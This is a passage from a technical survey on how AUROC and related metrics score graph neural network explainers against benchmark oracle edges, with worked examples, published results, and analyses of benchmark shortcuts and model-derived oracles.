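AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of oracle edges found so far against the share of other edges found so far, moving down the ranking one edge at a time. The area under it equals the fraction in the formula. *Prior-Informed Flow Matching for Graph Reconstruction* (2026) uses the same pairwise definition for a related task, recovering the hidden edges of a graph.

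Only the order of the scores affects AUROC, so squaring every positive score would leave it unchanged. GNNExplainer's mask values, which lie between 0 and 1, can therefore be compared with PGExplainer's scores, which have no fixed range. It also means that AUROC is the same whether the oracle edges score far above the other edges or only slightly above them.

### A worked example

Suppose a house node's computation graph contains the six house edges and four others. An explainer gives the house edges scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.30, and the other edges 0.85, 0.60, 0.20 and 0.10. The top two house edges outrank all four of the others, the next two outrank three, and the last two outrank two. The house edge therefore scores higher in 4 + 4 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 18 of the 24 pairs of a house edge and another edge, so AUROC is 18/24 = 0.75.

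If we add twenty distant edges to the list, each with a score of 0.01, every house edge outranks all twenty. This adds 120 pairs and 120 points, so AUROC rises to 138/144, or 0.96. The six top-ranked edges are the same as before, four house edges and two wrong ones.

The explainer loses six pairs in both cases, but the total number of pairs grows with the number of other edges. If the list included all 2,055 edges of BA-Shapes and every additional edge scored 0.01, AUROC would be 0.9995.

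### Which edges and predictions count

As the example shows, the choice of candidate edges affects AUROC. Luo and colleagues extract each node's computation graph before explaining the prediction, which excludes edges too far away to affect it. Evaluating on the whole graph would reward an explainer for giving low scores to edges the GNN could not have used.

The edge that explains a label may be missing from the graph. In *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026), one variant of BA-2Motifs has a third class, made by deleting one edge from the motif. The deleted edge is the reason for that label, so an explainer that scores only existing edges cannot identify it, and AUROC over those edges cannot measure whether an explainer found it.

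The choice of nodes also matters, because AUROC requires at least one oracle edge and one non-oracle edge. A base node in BA-Shapes is not part of a house motif, so its AUROC is undefined if only the edges of a node's own motif count as oracle edges.

The centre node of a grid in Tree-Grid has the opposite problem. If we ignore random edges, its computation graph contains 12 grid edges and one other edge, so AUROC is the share of grid edges that rank above the other edge. If the other edge ranks third, AUROC is 2/12, or 0.17, even though 11 of the 12 top-ranked edges are correct.

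The evaluator must also choose how to treat the edges of a neighbouring motif. If the edge with a score of 0.85 in the worked example belongs to a second house, counting it as wrong gives the original AUROC of 0.75. Counting it as an oracle edge gives 19 of 21 pairs, or 0.90, and leaving it out gives 16 of 18, or 0.89. The label rule can sometimes decide which treatment to use. In Synth-Dist, the label depends on the distance between two houses, so Di Mauro and colleagues count the edges of both as correct. In BA-Shapes, a node's label depends only on its own house, which is a reason to count the neighbour's edges as wrong.

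### Combining predictions, directions and ties

To score a benchmark with many predictions, researchers commonly either compute an AUROC for each prediction and average the results, or pool the edges from all predictions and compute a single AUROC. *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* uses the average, with equal weight for each test graph.

Pooling edge scores across nodes can lower the AUROC of a good explainer. Suppose one node's oracle edges score 0.9 and 0.8 and its other edges 0.7 and 0.6, while a second node's oracle edges score 0.5 and 0.4 and its other edges 0.3 and 0.2. Each ranking is perfect, so the average of the two AUROCs is 1. In the pooled list, the second node's oracle edges rank below the first node's other edges, and AUROC drops to 12/16, or 0.75. This matters for GNNExplainer, which learns a separate mask for each prediction, so a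 score of 0.6 need not mean the same thing in two masks. PGExplainer uses one network for all predictions, so its scores are more likely to share a scale.

Pooling can also raise the score of a useless explainer. For example, one node might have 10 oracle edges and 2 others, and a second node 2 oracle edges and 10 others. An explainer that gives every edge of the first node 0.8 and every edge of the second 0.2 has an AUROC of 0.5 on each node. The pooled AUROC is 120/144, or 0.83, because the node with more oracle edges got the higher scores.

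An explainer may score the two stored directions of an edge differently, since a message towards the classified node can matter more than one away from it. If the two directions always had equal scores, counting both would not change AUROC. But suppose the house edge with a score of 0.55 in the worked example is an average of 0.95 in one direction and 0.15 in the other, while the two directions of every other edge have equal scores. AUROC is then 0.75 if we average the two scores for each edge, 0.77 if we count the directions as separate edges, and 0.83 if we take the larger score.

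Ties are common when an explainer returns a subgraph instead of graded scores, because every edge inside it gets 1 and every edge outside it gets 0. Scoring the worked example this way, with six edges kept, produces 8 wins, 12 ties and 4 losses. AUROC falls from 0.75 to 14/24, or 0.58, although the six selected edges are the same.

A curve built from only a few thresholds loses information in the same way. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applies PGExplainer and other methods to circuits, the parts of a language model that carry out a particular task. Its main results build each curve from ten circuit sizes. When the study used every distinct score as a threshold, for the methods that provide such scores, PGExplainer fell from just above GCL, a graph-learning method, to just below it, and ACDC rose to the highest median. Removing message passing from GCL lowered the median AUROC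 from 0.946 to 0.926 with ten sizes, but from 0.945 to 0.858 with all thresholds.

### Published scores

Zhao and colleagues trained a three-layer GCN on 80% of the instances in each dataset, then evaluated explanations on all of them. They reran GNNExplainer and PGExplainer five times and report the mean and standard deviation. They also tested both explainers with the modification they used on MixMotif. The version of this modification in the table groups the GNN's internal representations of many graphs into about 20 clusters, then compares the explanation with the original graph by their distances to the cluster centres. They copied the scores for the four other explainers from earlier papers.

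| Explainer | Scores | BA-Shapes | Tree-Grid | Infection | MUTAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAD (gradients) | copied | 0.882 | 0.612 | 0.740 | 0.783 |
| ATT (attention) | copied | 0.815 | 0.667 | – | 0.765 |
| Gem | copied | 0.971 | – | – | 0.834 |
| RG-Explainer | copied | 0.985 | 0.927 | – | 0.873 |
| GNNExplainer | rerun | 0.931 ± 0.018 | 0.862 ± 0.022 | 0.922 ± 0.011 | 0.749 ± 0.019 |
| GNNExplainer, modified | new | 0.971 ± 0.013 | 0.924 ± 0.019 | 0.931 ± 0.008 | 0.789 ± 0.016 |
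| PGExplainer | rerun | 0.969 ± 0.007 | 0.927 ± 0.015 | 0.896 ± 0.006 | 0.837 ± 0.012 |
| PGExplainer, modified | new | 0.987 ± 0.005 | 0.947 ± 0.012 | 0.916 ± 0.006 | 0.945 ± 0.008 |

PGExplainer does better than GNNExplainer on three of the four benchmarks, but not on Infection. The modification raises the mean in every case, with the largest gain for PGExplainer on MUTAG.

The copied rows are harder to compare with the rest. ATT needs attention coefficients, so its scores describe a GAT, while the other methods explain a GCN. On MUTAG, RG-Explainer appears to beat PGExplainer by 3.6 points, but only because the comparison uses a rerun of PGExplainer. Luo and colleagues originally reported 0.873 for PGExplainer, the same as RG-Explainer's score.

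Tuning also affects the results. Zhao and colleagues chose the strength of their modification by grid search but don't state what they optimized. If it was AUROC, they used the oracle edges to tune the method as well as to grade it. Luo and colleagues report that some scores in their supplement are higher than in their main results because they tuned PGExplainer's settings on validation data. They also varied the penalties on mask size and intermediate mask values. AUROC stayed between 0.96 and 0.97 on BA-Shapes, but the plotted scores on BA-Community range from about 0.4 to nearly 1. Someone explaining a real graph has no oracle edges to use for choosing these settings.

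Percentage gains in AUROC can be misleading because random scores get 0.5. Luo and colleagues report that PGExplainer improves on GNNExplainer by 24.7% on BA-2Motifs, where AUROC rises from 0.742 to 0.926. In the same comparison, the share of pairs in the wrong order falls by 71%, from 0.258 to 0.074.

### High scores from unstable explanations

GNNExplainer's AUROC of 0.862 on Tree-Grid is an average over runs that often disagreed about which edges mattered most. On average, 4.39 edges appeared in only one of two runs' top-six selections, so about two of the six changed between runs. On MUTAG, this average was 4.78.

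AUROC can be high despite this disagreement because a grid has 12 edges and the comparison covers only six. An explainer that always ranked the 12 grid edges first, but in a random order each time, would have an AUROC of 1. Two random selections of six from those 12 edges share three on average, so the average distance between runs would be 6, more than GNNExplainer's 4.39. AUROC cannot detect this instability because it does not change when oracle edges swap places with each other.

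PGExplainer was more consistent, with a distance of 3.42 on MUTAG. On Tree-Grid, its distance was 0.74 for the single top edge but 0.46 for the top four, so two runs tended to agree on the four most important edges while disagreeing about which came first.

With the modification, PGExplainer's distance on the top six edges in Tree-Grid fell from 1.38 to 0.13, and GNNExplainer's fell to 2.21. The explanations are more reproducible but not necessarily correct, since an explainer that ranked edges by their position in the data file would have a distance of zero.

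### The same explainers near chance

Rong, Wang and colleagues (2023) report much lower scores for the same methods in *Efficient GNN Explanation via Learning Removal-based Attribution*. They propose LARA, an explainer that scores nodes instead of edges, and compute AUROC on nodes, with the motif's nodes as the correct answer. For explainers that score edges, they give each node the average score of its edges.

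The table sets their results beside edge-level scores. The 2020 columns come from Luo and colleagues and the 2022 columns from Zhao and colleagues.

| Benchmark | GNNExplainer, edges (2020) | GNNExplainer, edges (2022) | GNNExplainer, nodes (2023) | PGExplainer, edges (2020) | PGExplainer, edges (2022) | PGExplainer, nodes (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.925 | 0.931 | 0.448 | 0.963 | 0.969 | 0.517 |
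| BA-Community | 0.836 | – | 0.441 | 0.945 | – | 0.443 |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.948 | – | 0.612 | 0.987 | – | 0.626 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.875 | 0.862 | – | 0.907 | 0.927 | – |
| BA-2Motifs | 0.742 | – | 0.487 | 0.926 | – | 0.268 |
| MUTAG | 0.727 | 0.749 | – | 0.873 | 0.837 | – |

The two sets of edge-level scores differ by at most 0.036. On benchmarks with both edge-level and node-level scores, the node-level scores are 0.26 to 0.66 lower. PGExplainer scores 0.268 on BA-2Motifs, which is far below chance, and reversing its ranking would give 0.732. LARA scores 0.913 on BA-2Motifs but 0.466 on BA-Shapes, where PGExplainer scores highest of the four explainers compared.

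At least three things changed between the high and low scores. One is the conversion of edge scores to node scores, which can change AUROC substantially. In the worked example, suppose the 0.95 and 0.90 edges join the roof to the upper corners, the 0.80 edge joins the upper corners to each other, the 0.70 and 0.55 edges are the sides, and the 0.30 edge is the floor. The 0.85 edge connects the lower corner on the 0.70 side to a base node, and the remaining three edges connect that base node to three other nodes. AUROC is 0.75 on the edges, 0.90 on the nodes if each node gets the average of its edge scores, and 0.95 if each gets the sum.

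The conversion raises AUROC here but can also lower it. If a node's score is the sum of its edge scores, a hub with 30 edges at 0.1 each would get 3.0, more than any node in the house. If it is the average, a base node whose only edge in the computation graph has a high score can outrank a corner of the house.

The second change is the GNN. Rong and colleagues took their trained GNNs, along with the code for GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, from a replication of the PGExplainer paper. Lustrewilkin notes in *PGExplainer*, a copy of the original code repository, that this replication used different GCN models. On BA-Community, the replication's GNN has a test accuracy of 0.72, compared with 0.93 for the one that Luo and colleagues trained. But low accuracy cannot explain the largest drop, PGExplainer's fall in AUROC from 0.926 to 0.268 on BA-2Motifs, because both GNNs classify every test graph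 in that dataset correctly.

The third change is which predictions are evaluated. Rong and colleagues evaluate only the test set, which on BA-Shapes is 70 nodes. About 30 of these would be base nodes in a random split, and they don't specify what the correct explanation of a base node is. Luo and colleagues' description of their evaluation doesn't specify which nodes they explain, how they combine the two directions of an edge, or whether they pool edges or average over predictions, so anyone replicating the result has to guess or work it out from the code.

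Rerunning the published models with one change at a time would show how much each change affects the score. PGExplainer's scores of 0.963 and 0.517 on BA-Shapes come from two different tests, and neither is a general measure of the method's quality.

### Precision, average precision and overlap

Several other measures use the same oracle edges but concentrate on the top of the ranking:

- Precision at K is the share of the K top-ranked edges that are oracle edges.
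- Jaccard overlap is the number of edges that are in both the explanation and the oracle, divided by the number that are in at least one of them.
- Average precision goes down the ranking, notes the precision each time it reaches an oracle edge, and averages those values.

In the worked example, the top six edges include four oracle edges, so precision at 6 is 0.67. The explanation and the oracle together contain eight distinct edges, so the Jaccard overlap is 4/8, or 0.50. The oracle edges rank 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 and 8, so average precision is the mean of 1/1, 2/2, 3/4, 4/5, 5/7 and 6/8, or 0.84.

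The table adds a third case, modelled on a house next to a hub in BA-Shapes. It has six oracle edges and 100 others, and six of the hub's edges rank above every edge in the house.

| Ranking | AUROC | Average precision | Precision at 6 | Jaccard overlap of top 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six oracle edges, four others | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| The same with twenty distant edges | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
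| House next to a hub | 0.94 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |

The hub case has an AUROC of 0.94, slightly above GNNExplainer's published average on BA-Shapes, even though its six top-ranked edges are all wrong. AUROC is high because the house edges still outrank the other 94 wrong edges. Whether this is a good explanation depends on its use. If people will look only at a drawing of the top few edges, precision describes what they see better than AUROC does.

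Unlike AUROC, precision at K and Jaccard overlap require choosing a size for the explanation. *TopoSHAP* (2026) scores explanations as sets of nodes and gives each set as many nodes as the annotated motif, a number that is unknown outside a benchmark. When nodes tie at the cut-off, it picks the one with the lower index, which favours base nodes over motif nodes if the generator numbers the base nodes first.

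Average precision needs no cut-off, but its value for random scores is roughly the share of oracle edges among the candidates. This share is about 6% for the house next to a hub and 92% for the centre of a grid in Tree-Grid, so an average precision of 0.80 is excellent for the house but worse than random for the grid.

Stricter measures can also exaggerate small mistakes. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026) reports both AUROC on BA-2Motifs and the share of graphs whose five top-ranked nodes are exactly the five motif nodes. If one motif node is ranked sixth and the other four are in the top five, the graph counts as a failure under the second measure, but its AUROC is still 0.99.

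Recent papers that report AUROC often score nodes and use newer datasets, so their results are not directly comparable with those in older tables. *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* evaluates GNNExplainer on two regression tasks, BA-Reg 1, where the correct answer is the five nodes of the planted motif, and BA-Reg 2, where it is the nodes of all the planted motifs. GNNExplainer learns only a node mask in these tests. The paper averages AUROC over five separately trained GNNs, so the spread of its scores also reflects differences between models. Luo and colleagues trained one GNN per dataset and repeated only the explanation.

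*QGShap* (2025) also uses BA-2Motifs but replaces AUROC with top-2 accuracy and graph explanation accuracy, a Jaccard overlap. GNNExplainer gets 0.50 on top-2 accuracy and 0.32 on overlap, and PGExplainer gets zero on both. The published results for PGExplainer on BA-2Motifs now include an edge-level AUROC of 0.926, a node-level AUROC of 0.268 and an overlap of zero. These results come from different GNNs, implementations and measures, and a paper that copies one as a baseline carries over all of those choices.

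## When the model does not use the oracle edges

AUROC compares an explainer's ranking of edges with the oracle edges chosen by the benchmark designer. The formula does not include the GNN, so AUROC measures faithfulness only if the GNN relies on the oracle edges and nothing else. If the GNN relies on other edges, a faithful explainer gets a lower score than an unfaithful one that ranks the oracle edges highest.

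Suppose a GNN recognizes a house by its roof triangle alone, which contains three of the six house edges. A faithful explainer would rank those three edges first and give every other edge the same low score. With four candidate edges outside the house, there are 24 pairs of one house edge and one outside edge. The explainer ranks the house edge higher in 12 pairs and ties the other 12, so AUROC is 0.75. An explainer that highlighted the whole house would score 1, although the model did not use half of those edges. More generally, if an explainer ranks a share f of the oracle edges first and all remaining edges tie, AUROC is 0.5 + f/2, however many other edges there are.

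Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. In *GraphFramEx*, Amara, Ying and colleagues (2022) ask users to choose between explaining the "phenomenon" (why a node has its label) and explaining the model (why the GNN predicts that label). A planted motif explains the label. A chemist looking for the cause of mutations may want that kind of explanation, but someone deciding whether to trust a GNN needs to know what the GNN uses.

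Faber and colleagues set out the main objections to these benchmarks in 2021. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, they first rejected the alternative of testing explanations by deleting parts of the graph. If a class means "contains motif A or motif B" and a graph contains both, deleting either one leaves the prediction unchanged, so the test wrongly treats each as unimportant. They therefore recommended synthetic graphs with known answers, but found five pitfalls in the existing ones. A GNN may need only part of the motif, or it may predict one class by default. A trivial rule may find the motif without using the GNN. The GNN may also perform badly, or its architecture may force it to use edges outside the motif. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) also reported common pitfalls in synthetic data generation, evaluation metrics, and the presentation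 of explanations.

### Part of the motif can be enough

A GNN need not learn a whole motif if part of it is enough to predict the label. For example, a GNN that recognized a house by its square alone would use four of the house's six edges, and a faithful explainer would have an AUROC of 0.83 if it scored all other edges equally.

Published AUROCs for GNNExplainer and PGExplainer on BA-Shapes range from 0.925 to 0.969. Either the GNNs in those tests made some use of nearly the whole house, or the explainers highlighted edges that the GNNs ignored. Testing a GNN on parts of a house would not show which is true, because a GNN that gives the same answer for each part alone may still use both parts when both are present. In that case, the whole house is the right explanation.

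*DT+GNN* (2022) builds a GNN from decision trees, so a person can read the rule it has learned. On Tree-Cycles, where the motif is a ring of six nodes, the model's first layer finds nodes with exactly two edges and its second finds nodes connected to them, which is enough to separate the rings from the tree. To classify a node in a ring, the model needs only the number of edges that each of the node's two neighbours has, which involves four of the six ring edges. The oracle marks all six, so a faithful explainer would lose points for leaving out the two edges on the far side.

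### One class can be the default

On BA-2Motifs, DT+GNN learns to recognize only the house motif and predicts "cycle" for every other graph. Its explanations are correct for the house graphs but wrong for the cycle graphs, because the model has learned no features of a cycle that an explanation could highlight.

A faithful explainer of such a model would have nothing to highlight in a cycle graph. If it gave every edge there the same score, its AUROC would be 0.5 on cycles, so even a perfect 1 on houses would bring the average to only 0.75. A much higher average would count against the explainer, since it could come only from highlighting cycles that the model ignores. Luo and colleagues' AUROC of 0.926 for PGExplainer on this benchmark is therefore a good result only if their GNN had learned both motifs.

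### The label can follow a second rule

Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, found that three of four synthetic benchmarks contain a second rule that predicts the label perfectly. They trained three kinds of GNN on each benchmark:

- GIN, which adds up the messages from a node's neighbours.
- GraphConv (GC), which trains separate weights for a node and for its neighbours.
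- GESN, which applies a single layer repeatedly, with weights that keep their initial values throughout.

Fontanesi and colleagues scored explanations by AUROC on nodes, with the motif as the oracle. One of their explainers, CAM, splits the model's output into a contribution from each node. On the three benchmarks, CAM scored 0.84 to 1 for GIN and GC but only 0.70 to 0.81 for GESN. Differences in accuracy cannot explain this gap, because the best model of each kind classified every training, validation and test graph correctly.

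Differences in average degree, the average number of edges attached to each node, can explain why a GNN does not use the oracle edges. In BA-2Motifs, every graph has 25 nodes. Graphs with a cycle have 25 edges and an average degree of 2, while graphs with a house have 26 edges and an average degree of 2.08. In BA2grid, where one class has a 3-by-3 grid and the other has no motif, the average degree is 1.87 to 1.93 without the grid and 2.20 to 2.40 with it. In Grid-House, the ranges for the two classes are 2.06 to 2.30 and 2.34 to 2.50. A GNN can classify all the graphs in each dataset by comparing their average degree with a threshold, without recognizing any motif.

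Balancing graph size across the classes does not remove this shortcut. Longa and colleagues gave both classes of their Grid benchmark the same average number of nodes, but a grid has 12 edges for nine nodes, while the base graphs have about one edge per node. Replacing base nodes with a grid therefore raises the average degree.

Fontanesi and colleagues wrote a second oracle for the degree rule, in which the correct answer is every node with more than three edges, and scored the explanations again. The table compares the two oracles for CAM and integrated gradients (IG). IG adds up the gradient of the output as the input changes from a blank baseline to its real value.

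| Benchmark | GNN | CAM, motif oracle | CAM, degree oracle | IG, motif oracle | IG, degree oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA2grid | GESN | 0.806 | 1.0 | 0.808 | 1.0 |
| BA2grid | GIN | 0.954 | 0.822 | 0.863 | 1.0 |
| BA2grid | GC | 1.0 | 0.731 | 0.904 | 0.952 |
| BA-2Motifs | GESN | 0.769 | 1.0 | 0.776 | 1.0 |
| BA-2Motifs | GIN | 0.911 | 0.812 | 1.0 | 0.412 |
| BA-2Motifs | GC | 0.843 | 0.965 | 0.893 | 0.958 |
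| Grid-House | GESN | 0.696 | 1.0 | 0.777 | 0.987 |
| Grid-House | GIN | 0.903 | 0.847 | 0.834 | 1.0 |
| Grid-House | GC | 0.953 | 0.9 | 0.823 | 1.0 |

For GESN, both explainers agree almost perfectly with the degree oracle on all three benchmarks, so a researcher who used only the motif oracle would have blamed the explainers for what the GNN had learned.

Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that GIN and GC learned the motifs, but the evidence for that is mixed. On BA-2Motifs, both explainers agree better with the degree oracle than with the motif oracle for GC. On Grid-House, IG's explanations of GIN and GC score perfectly against the degree oracle. They attribute IG's behaviour to the lack of informative node features, which makes gradients largest at well-connected nodes whatever the model has learned. That is plausible, but it also weakens the evidence from IG about GESN, so the argument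 depends mainly on CAM. They also chose to leave nodes with exactly three edges out of the degree oracle, although those nodes raise the average degree above 2 too.

The fourth benchmark, House-Color, labels graphs by the colour of a house. Its two classes have the same range of average degrees, and CAM and IG both scored at least 0.947 against the motif for every GNN.

### Biased training data

Zhao and colleagues built MixMotif so that a GNN can learn a shortcut, predicting the type of motif from the base. A mix ratio γ sets how strongly each motif favours one base. According to the longer version of their paper, *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (2023), a motif joins its favourite base with probability 2γ/3 + 1/3 and each of the other two with probability (1 − γ)/3. At γ = 0 all three bases are equally likely. At γ = 0.7 the favourite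 has a probability of 0.8 and the others have 0.1 each.

They generated 3,000 graphs at each setting, trained one GNN on each set, and tuned the explainers on the clean GNN. They then applied the explainers to the biased GNN without retuning them. This order matters because the motif is a reasonable oracle for tuning only if the GNN uses it.

The biased GNN's accuracy was 0.994 on test graphs with the bias and 0.765 on those without it, so its explanations should favour the motif less than the clean GNN's do. PGExplainer's AUROC against the motif nevertheless rose slightly, to 0.748, while the modified version's fell to 0.266.

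The accuracies do not fit the formula, however. At γ = 0.7, a GNN that used only the base would be right about 80% of the time on biased data. The biased GNN was right 99.4% of the time, so if the formula is correct, it must also have used the motif. Each unusual pairing, such as a cycle on a ladder, makes up 1 in 30 biased graphs and 1 in 9 clean ones, so moving to clean data could multiply the error rate by at most 3.3, from 0.6% to 2%. The measured error rate was 23.5%. Either the two test sets differed in some other respect, or the pairing in the data was stronger than the formula implies.

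The mismatch does not justify PGExplainer's score hardly changing between two GNNs that behave very differently on the same clean graphs. But it makes the modified version's 0.266 even harder to judge, because it is unclear how much the biased GNN used the motif.

### A ranking that ignores the model

Faber and colleagues list personalized PageRank among the trivial explanations. It ranks nodes by simulating a random walk from the node to be explained. At each step, the walk either crosses a random edge or, with a fixed probability, jumps back to the start. A node's score is the long-run share of time the walk spends there. The method uses only the graph and the starting node, so the ranking would be the same for a well-trained GNN and one with random weights.

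Amara and colleagues found that personalized PageRank performed best of all the methods they compared on the synthetic node-classification benchmarks. It scores a house highly because the house is close to the start of the walk and has only one exit. Suppose the walk starts at the roof, and the house connects to the base graph at a lower corner. The roof and the upper corners have no edges leaving the house, so the walk can leave on the third step at the earliest. The chance that it leaves on that step is 1/18, which is the 1/6 chance of being at that lower corner after two steps times the 1/3 chance of then taking the outside edge. After that, the walk spreads thinly over hubs with many edges.

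PageRank can be faithful to a GNN only by coincidence. If it scores highest on a benchmark, high scores there mostly reflect finding the small cluster of nodes around the target, so they are weak evidence that any other explainer has identified what the model uses. Reporting PageRank's score alongside the others is a simple precaution. On Amara and colleagues' tasks with more complex graphs, gradient-based methods did better than PageRank, though no method was best on every measure.

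### Weak GNNs and unsuitable architectures

An explainer cannot find the motif in a GNN that never learned it. Amara and colleagues surveyed eleven papers that introduced explainers and listed the GNN's test accuracy for seven of them, ranging from 0.48 to 1.00. For the other four, a reader cannot tell whether a low score comes from the explainer or from the GNN.

A GNN's architecture may make it use edges outside the motif, even if the GNN is accurate. In a GCN, the coefficient on a message depends on the number of edges at both ends. For example, in a house motif, a lower corner has a degree of 3 and an upper corner 4, counting each node's connection to itself, so the coefficient on the edge between them is 1/√12, or 0.29. If the lower corner also connects to the base graph, its degree is 4 and the coefficient drops to 0.25. The connecting edge has therefore reduced a message inside the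 house by 13%. An explainer that gives the connecting edge a moderate score is right about the GCN, but AUROC counts it as an error if the score is higher than that of even one house edge.

### Benchmarks built to avoid these failures

Faber and colleagues designed three benchmarks to avoid the pitfalls: Infection, Community and Negative Evidence. In Infection, a node's label is its distance from the nearest infected node, so a GNN has to trace the entire path to get the label right. Closeness to the target also does not identify the path. In Longa and colleagues' version, each node receives about four edges, so a two-step path contains only two of the roughly 20 edges within two steps of the target.

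The default-class problem remains for nodes far from any infection, because a GNN could predict the default class whenever it finds no infected node nearby.

In the code that accompanies *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, the default GNN has four GraphConv layers, and its classifier uses the output of every layer. Each experiment runs ten times. Negative Evidence uses a one-layer GNN, so only the edges at a node can affect its prediction.

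The GNNs in these tests had accuracies between 0.81 and 1.00. Gradient-based methods gave mixed results, while GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer, which are designed for graphs, did not do well. No method did well on all three benchmarks.

Later comparisons have not identified a single best explainer either. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* lists several of these comparisons. SubgraphX, which searches for important connected subgraphs, did best on graphs from the ShapeGGen generator and in a separate study of real datasets. Gradient methods did best on three other real datasets and in a study of malware. When Amara and colleagues tried their framework on a new dataset, the best explainer was one that their decision tree does not recommend for any measure. These studies use different GNNs, oracles and measures, so we can't tell which of these differences causes the disagreement.

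Tortorella argues that the synthetic graphs are too easy, which makes explainers look better than they are, and that realistic datasets are too scarce for reliable comparisons. He proposes deriving oracles from real graph-classification datasets with the Weisfeiler–Leman algorithm, which gives each node a colour and then repeatedly recolours it according to its own colour and those of its neighbours. After several rounds, a colour stands for a particular kind of neighbourhood. Message-passing GNNs cannot distinguish two nodes with the same colour, so oracles built from the colours describe patterns that a GNN could detect, although a given GNN may not use them.

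### Checking what the GNN learned

The usual safeguard is to score explanations only for accurate GNNs. *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (2024), for example, tests attention-based edge scores on BA-Shapes and Infection, and says they can be expected to match the oracle only "for GATs with sufficient performance".

The accuracy a model needs depends on the task. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses a version of Infection that starts with 2% of the nodes infected. At every time step, each carrier infects each neighbour with a fixed probability, and the recorded chains of infection serve as the oracle. No classifier can always be right about a random process, so the paper compares its GNN with an oracle predictor. The oracle predictor was right 83.1% of the time and the GNN 82.51%, so the GNN had learned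 almost everything there was to learn. It would still fail Longa and colleagues' requirement of 95% training accuracy. GESN meets that requirement on BA-2Motifs with 100% accuracy, even though it appears to rely on average degree.

A more direct check is to test the GNN on graphs where the suspected shortcut no longer works, as Zhao and colleagues did with the clean version of MixMotif. For BA-2Motifs, a researcher could add one edge to the base of every cycle graph, so that all graphs have 26 edges. A GNN that relied on average degree would then classify every graph as a house and be right half the time, while one that recognized houses would hardly be affected. Such a test can catch only shortcuts that somebody has already thought of. A researcher could also retrain the GNN on graphs without the oracle edges and see how far its accuracy falls.

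Comparing architectures can reveal unsuspected shortcuts. Fontanesi and colleagues found the degree rule because one of their three GNNs had lower scores than the others. Many earlier comparisons of explainers used a single architecture, so they could not have found a shortcut this way. *BAGEL* covered four architectures and nine explainers. Longa and colleagues tested twelve explainers on eight architectures and found that the best explainer changes from one dataset to another, and that methods that work for some architectures fail for others. A low score for one architecture may mean that the explainer does not suit it or that the GNN has learned a different rule. Telling these apart requires some independent knowledge of what the GNN does.

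### An oracle derived from the model

One way to get that knowledge is to start with a GNN whose rule is known and derive the correct edges from the rule. *A True-to-the-Model Axiomatic Benchmark for Graph-Based Explainers* (Monti, Bajardi and colleagues, 2024) does this for node-feature explanations, and *A True-to-the-model Benchmark for Edge-level Attributions of GNN Explainers* (Nerini, Bonchi and Panisson, 2025) does it for edges.

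Nerini and colleagues do not train their GNN. They set its weights by hand so that it imitates label propagation, a simple method in which each unlabelled node takes the majority label of its neighbours. With two classes, which we can call red and blue, the GNN works as follows:

1. A node known to be red starts as (1, 0), a node known to be blue as (0, 1), and an unlabelled node as (0, 0).
2. Each node adds up its neighbours' vectors, and the weights turn the total into the two margins (red − blue, blue − red). The layer then replaces the negative margin with zero.
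3. If there is a second layer, the GNN rescales each vector to a length of 1, so that every coloured neighbour counts equally, and repeats step 2.
4. The output step subtracts the second number from the first and applies a sigmoid function, which turns the difference into a score between 0 and 1. A score above 0.5 means red.

Suppose a one-layer version classifies a node with three red neighbours and one blue neighbour. The margins are 2 and −2, the vector becomes (2, 0), and the score is 0.88, so the model classifies the node as red.

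Nerini and colleagues define an important subgraph as a set of edges whose removal brings the probability of the predicted class down to 0.5 or less, when removing any smaller part of the set would not. An edge is relevant if it belongs to at least one important subgraph. A good explainer should give every relevant edge a larger absolute score than it gives any irrelevant edge.

In the example, removing one red edge leaves two red neighbours and one blue, so the prediction does not change. Removing two red edges leaves a tie and a score of 0.5. Each pair of red edges is therefore an important subgraph, and all three red edges are relevant. This solves the problem of redundant evidence, because the oracle includes all three edges even though removing any one of them would not change the prediction.

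For two layers, Nerini and colleagues prove that the relevant edges are those to the target from neighbours that have the predicted colour after the first layer, and those to these neighbours from nodes that had that colour at the start. Suppose a target has three neighbours, a, b and c. Node a receives edges from two red nodes and one blue node, b from one red node, and c from two blue nodes and one red node. After one layer, a and b are red and c is blue, so the target becomes red by two to one. Five of the ten edges are relevant: those from a and b to the target, the two from red nodes to a, and the one from a red node to b.

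The edge from the red node to c is irrelevant, because c turns blue with or without it. Explainers repeatedly gave high scores to edges like this one, which carry the right colour to a neighbour that does not pass it on. Nerini and colleagues propose a correction that can be applied after running any explainer. If the edge from c to the target has a score below a threshold, the correction also lowers the scores of all edges leading to c. The threshold is 0 for methods that give positive and negative scores and 0.5 for GNNExplainer.

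They tested four explainers on random graphs and on the citation networks Cora, PubMed and OGBN-ArXiv. The explainers were GNNExplainer, integrated gradients, LRP (which divides the output among the inputs layer by layer) and Deconvolution (a modified gradient method). In each graph, 80% of the nodes started with a label. For up to 100 nodes per graph, they scored the explanations on the edges within two steps of the node, using both AUROC and the area under the precision–recall curve (PR-AUC), which is close to average precision. They prefer PR-AUC because most of these edges are irrelevant, and a few false positives then hardly change AUROC.

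The table shows the mean PR-AUC on the citation networks, before and after the correction.

| Explainer | Cora, before | Cora, after | PubMed, before | PubMed, after | OGBN-ArXiv, before | OGBN-ArXiv, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.991 | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.953 | 0.958 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.921 | 0.969 |
| Deconvolution | 0.913 | 0.997 | 0.953 | 0.987 | 0.657 | 0.962 |
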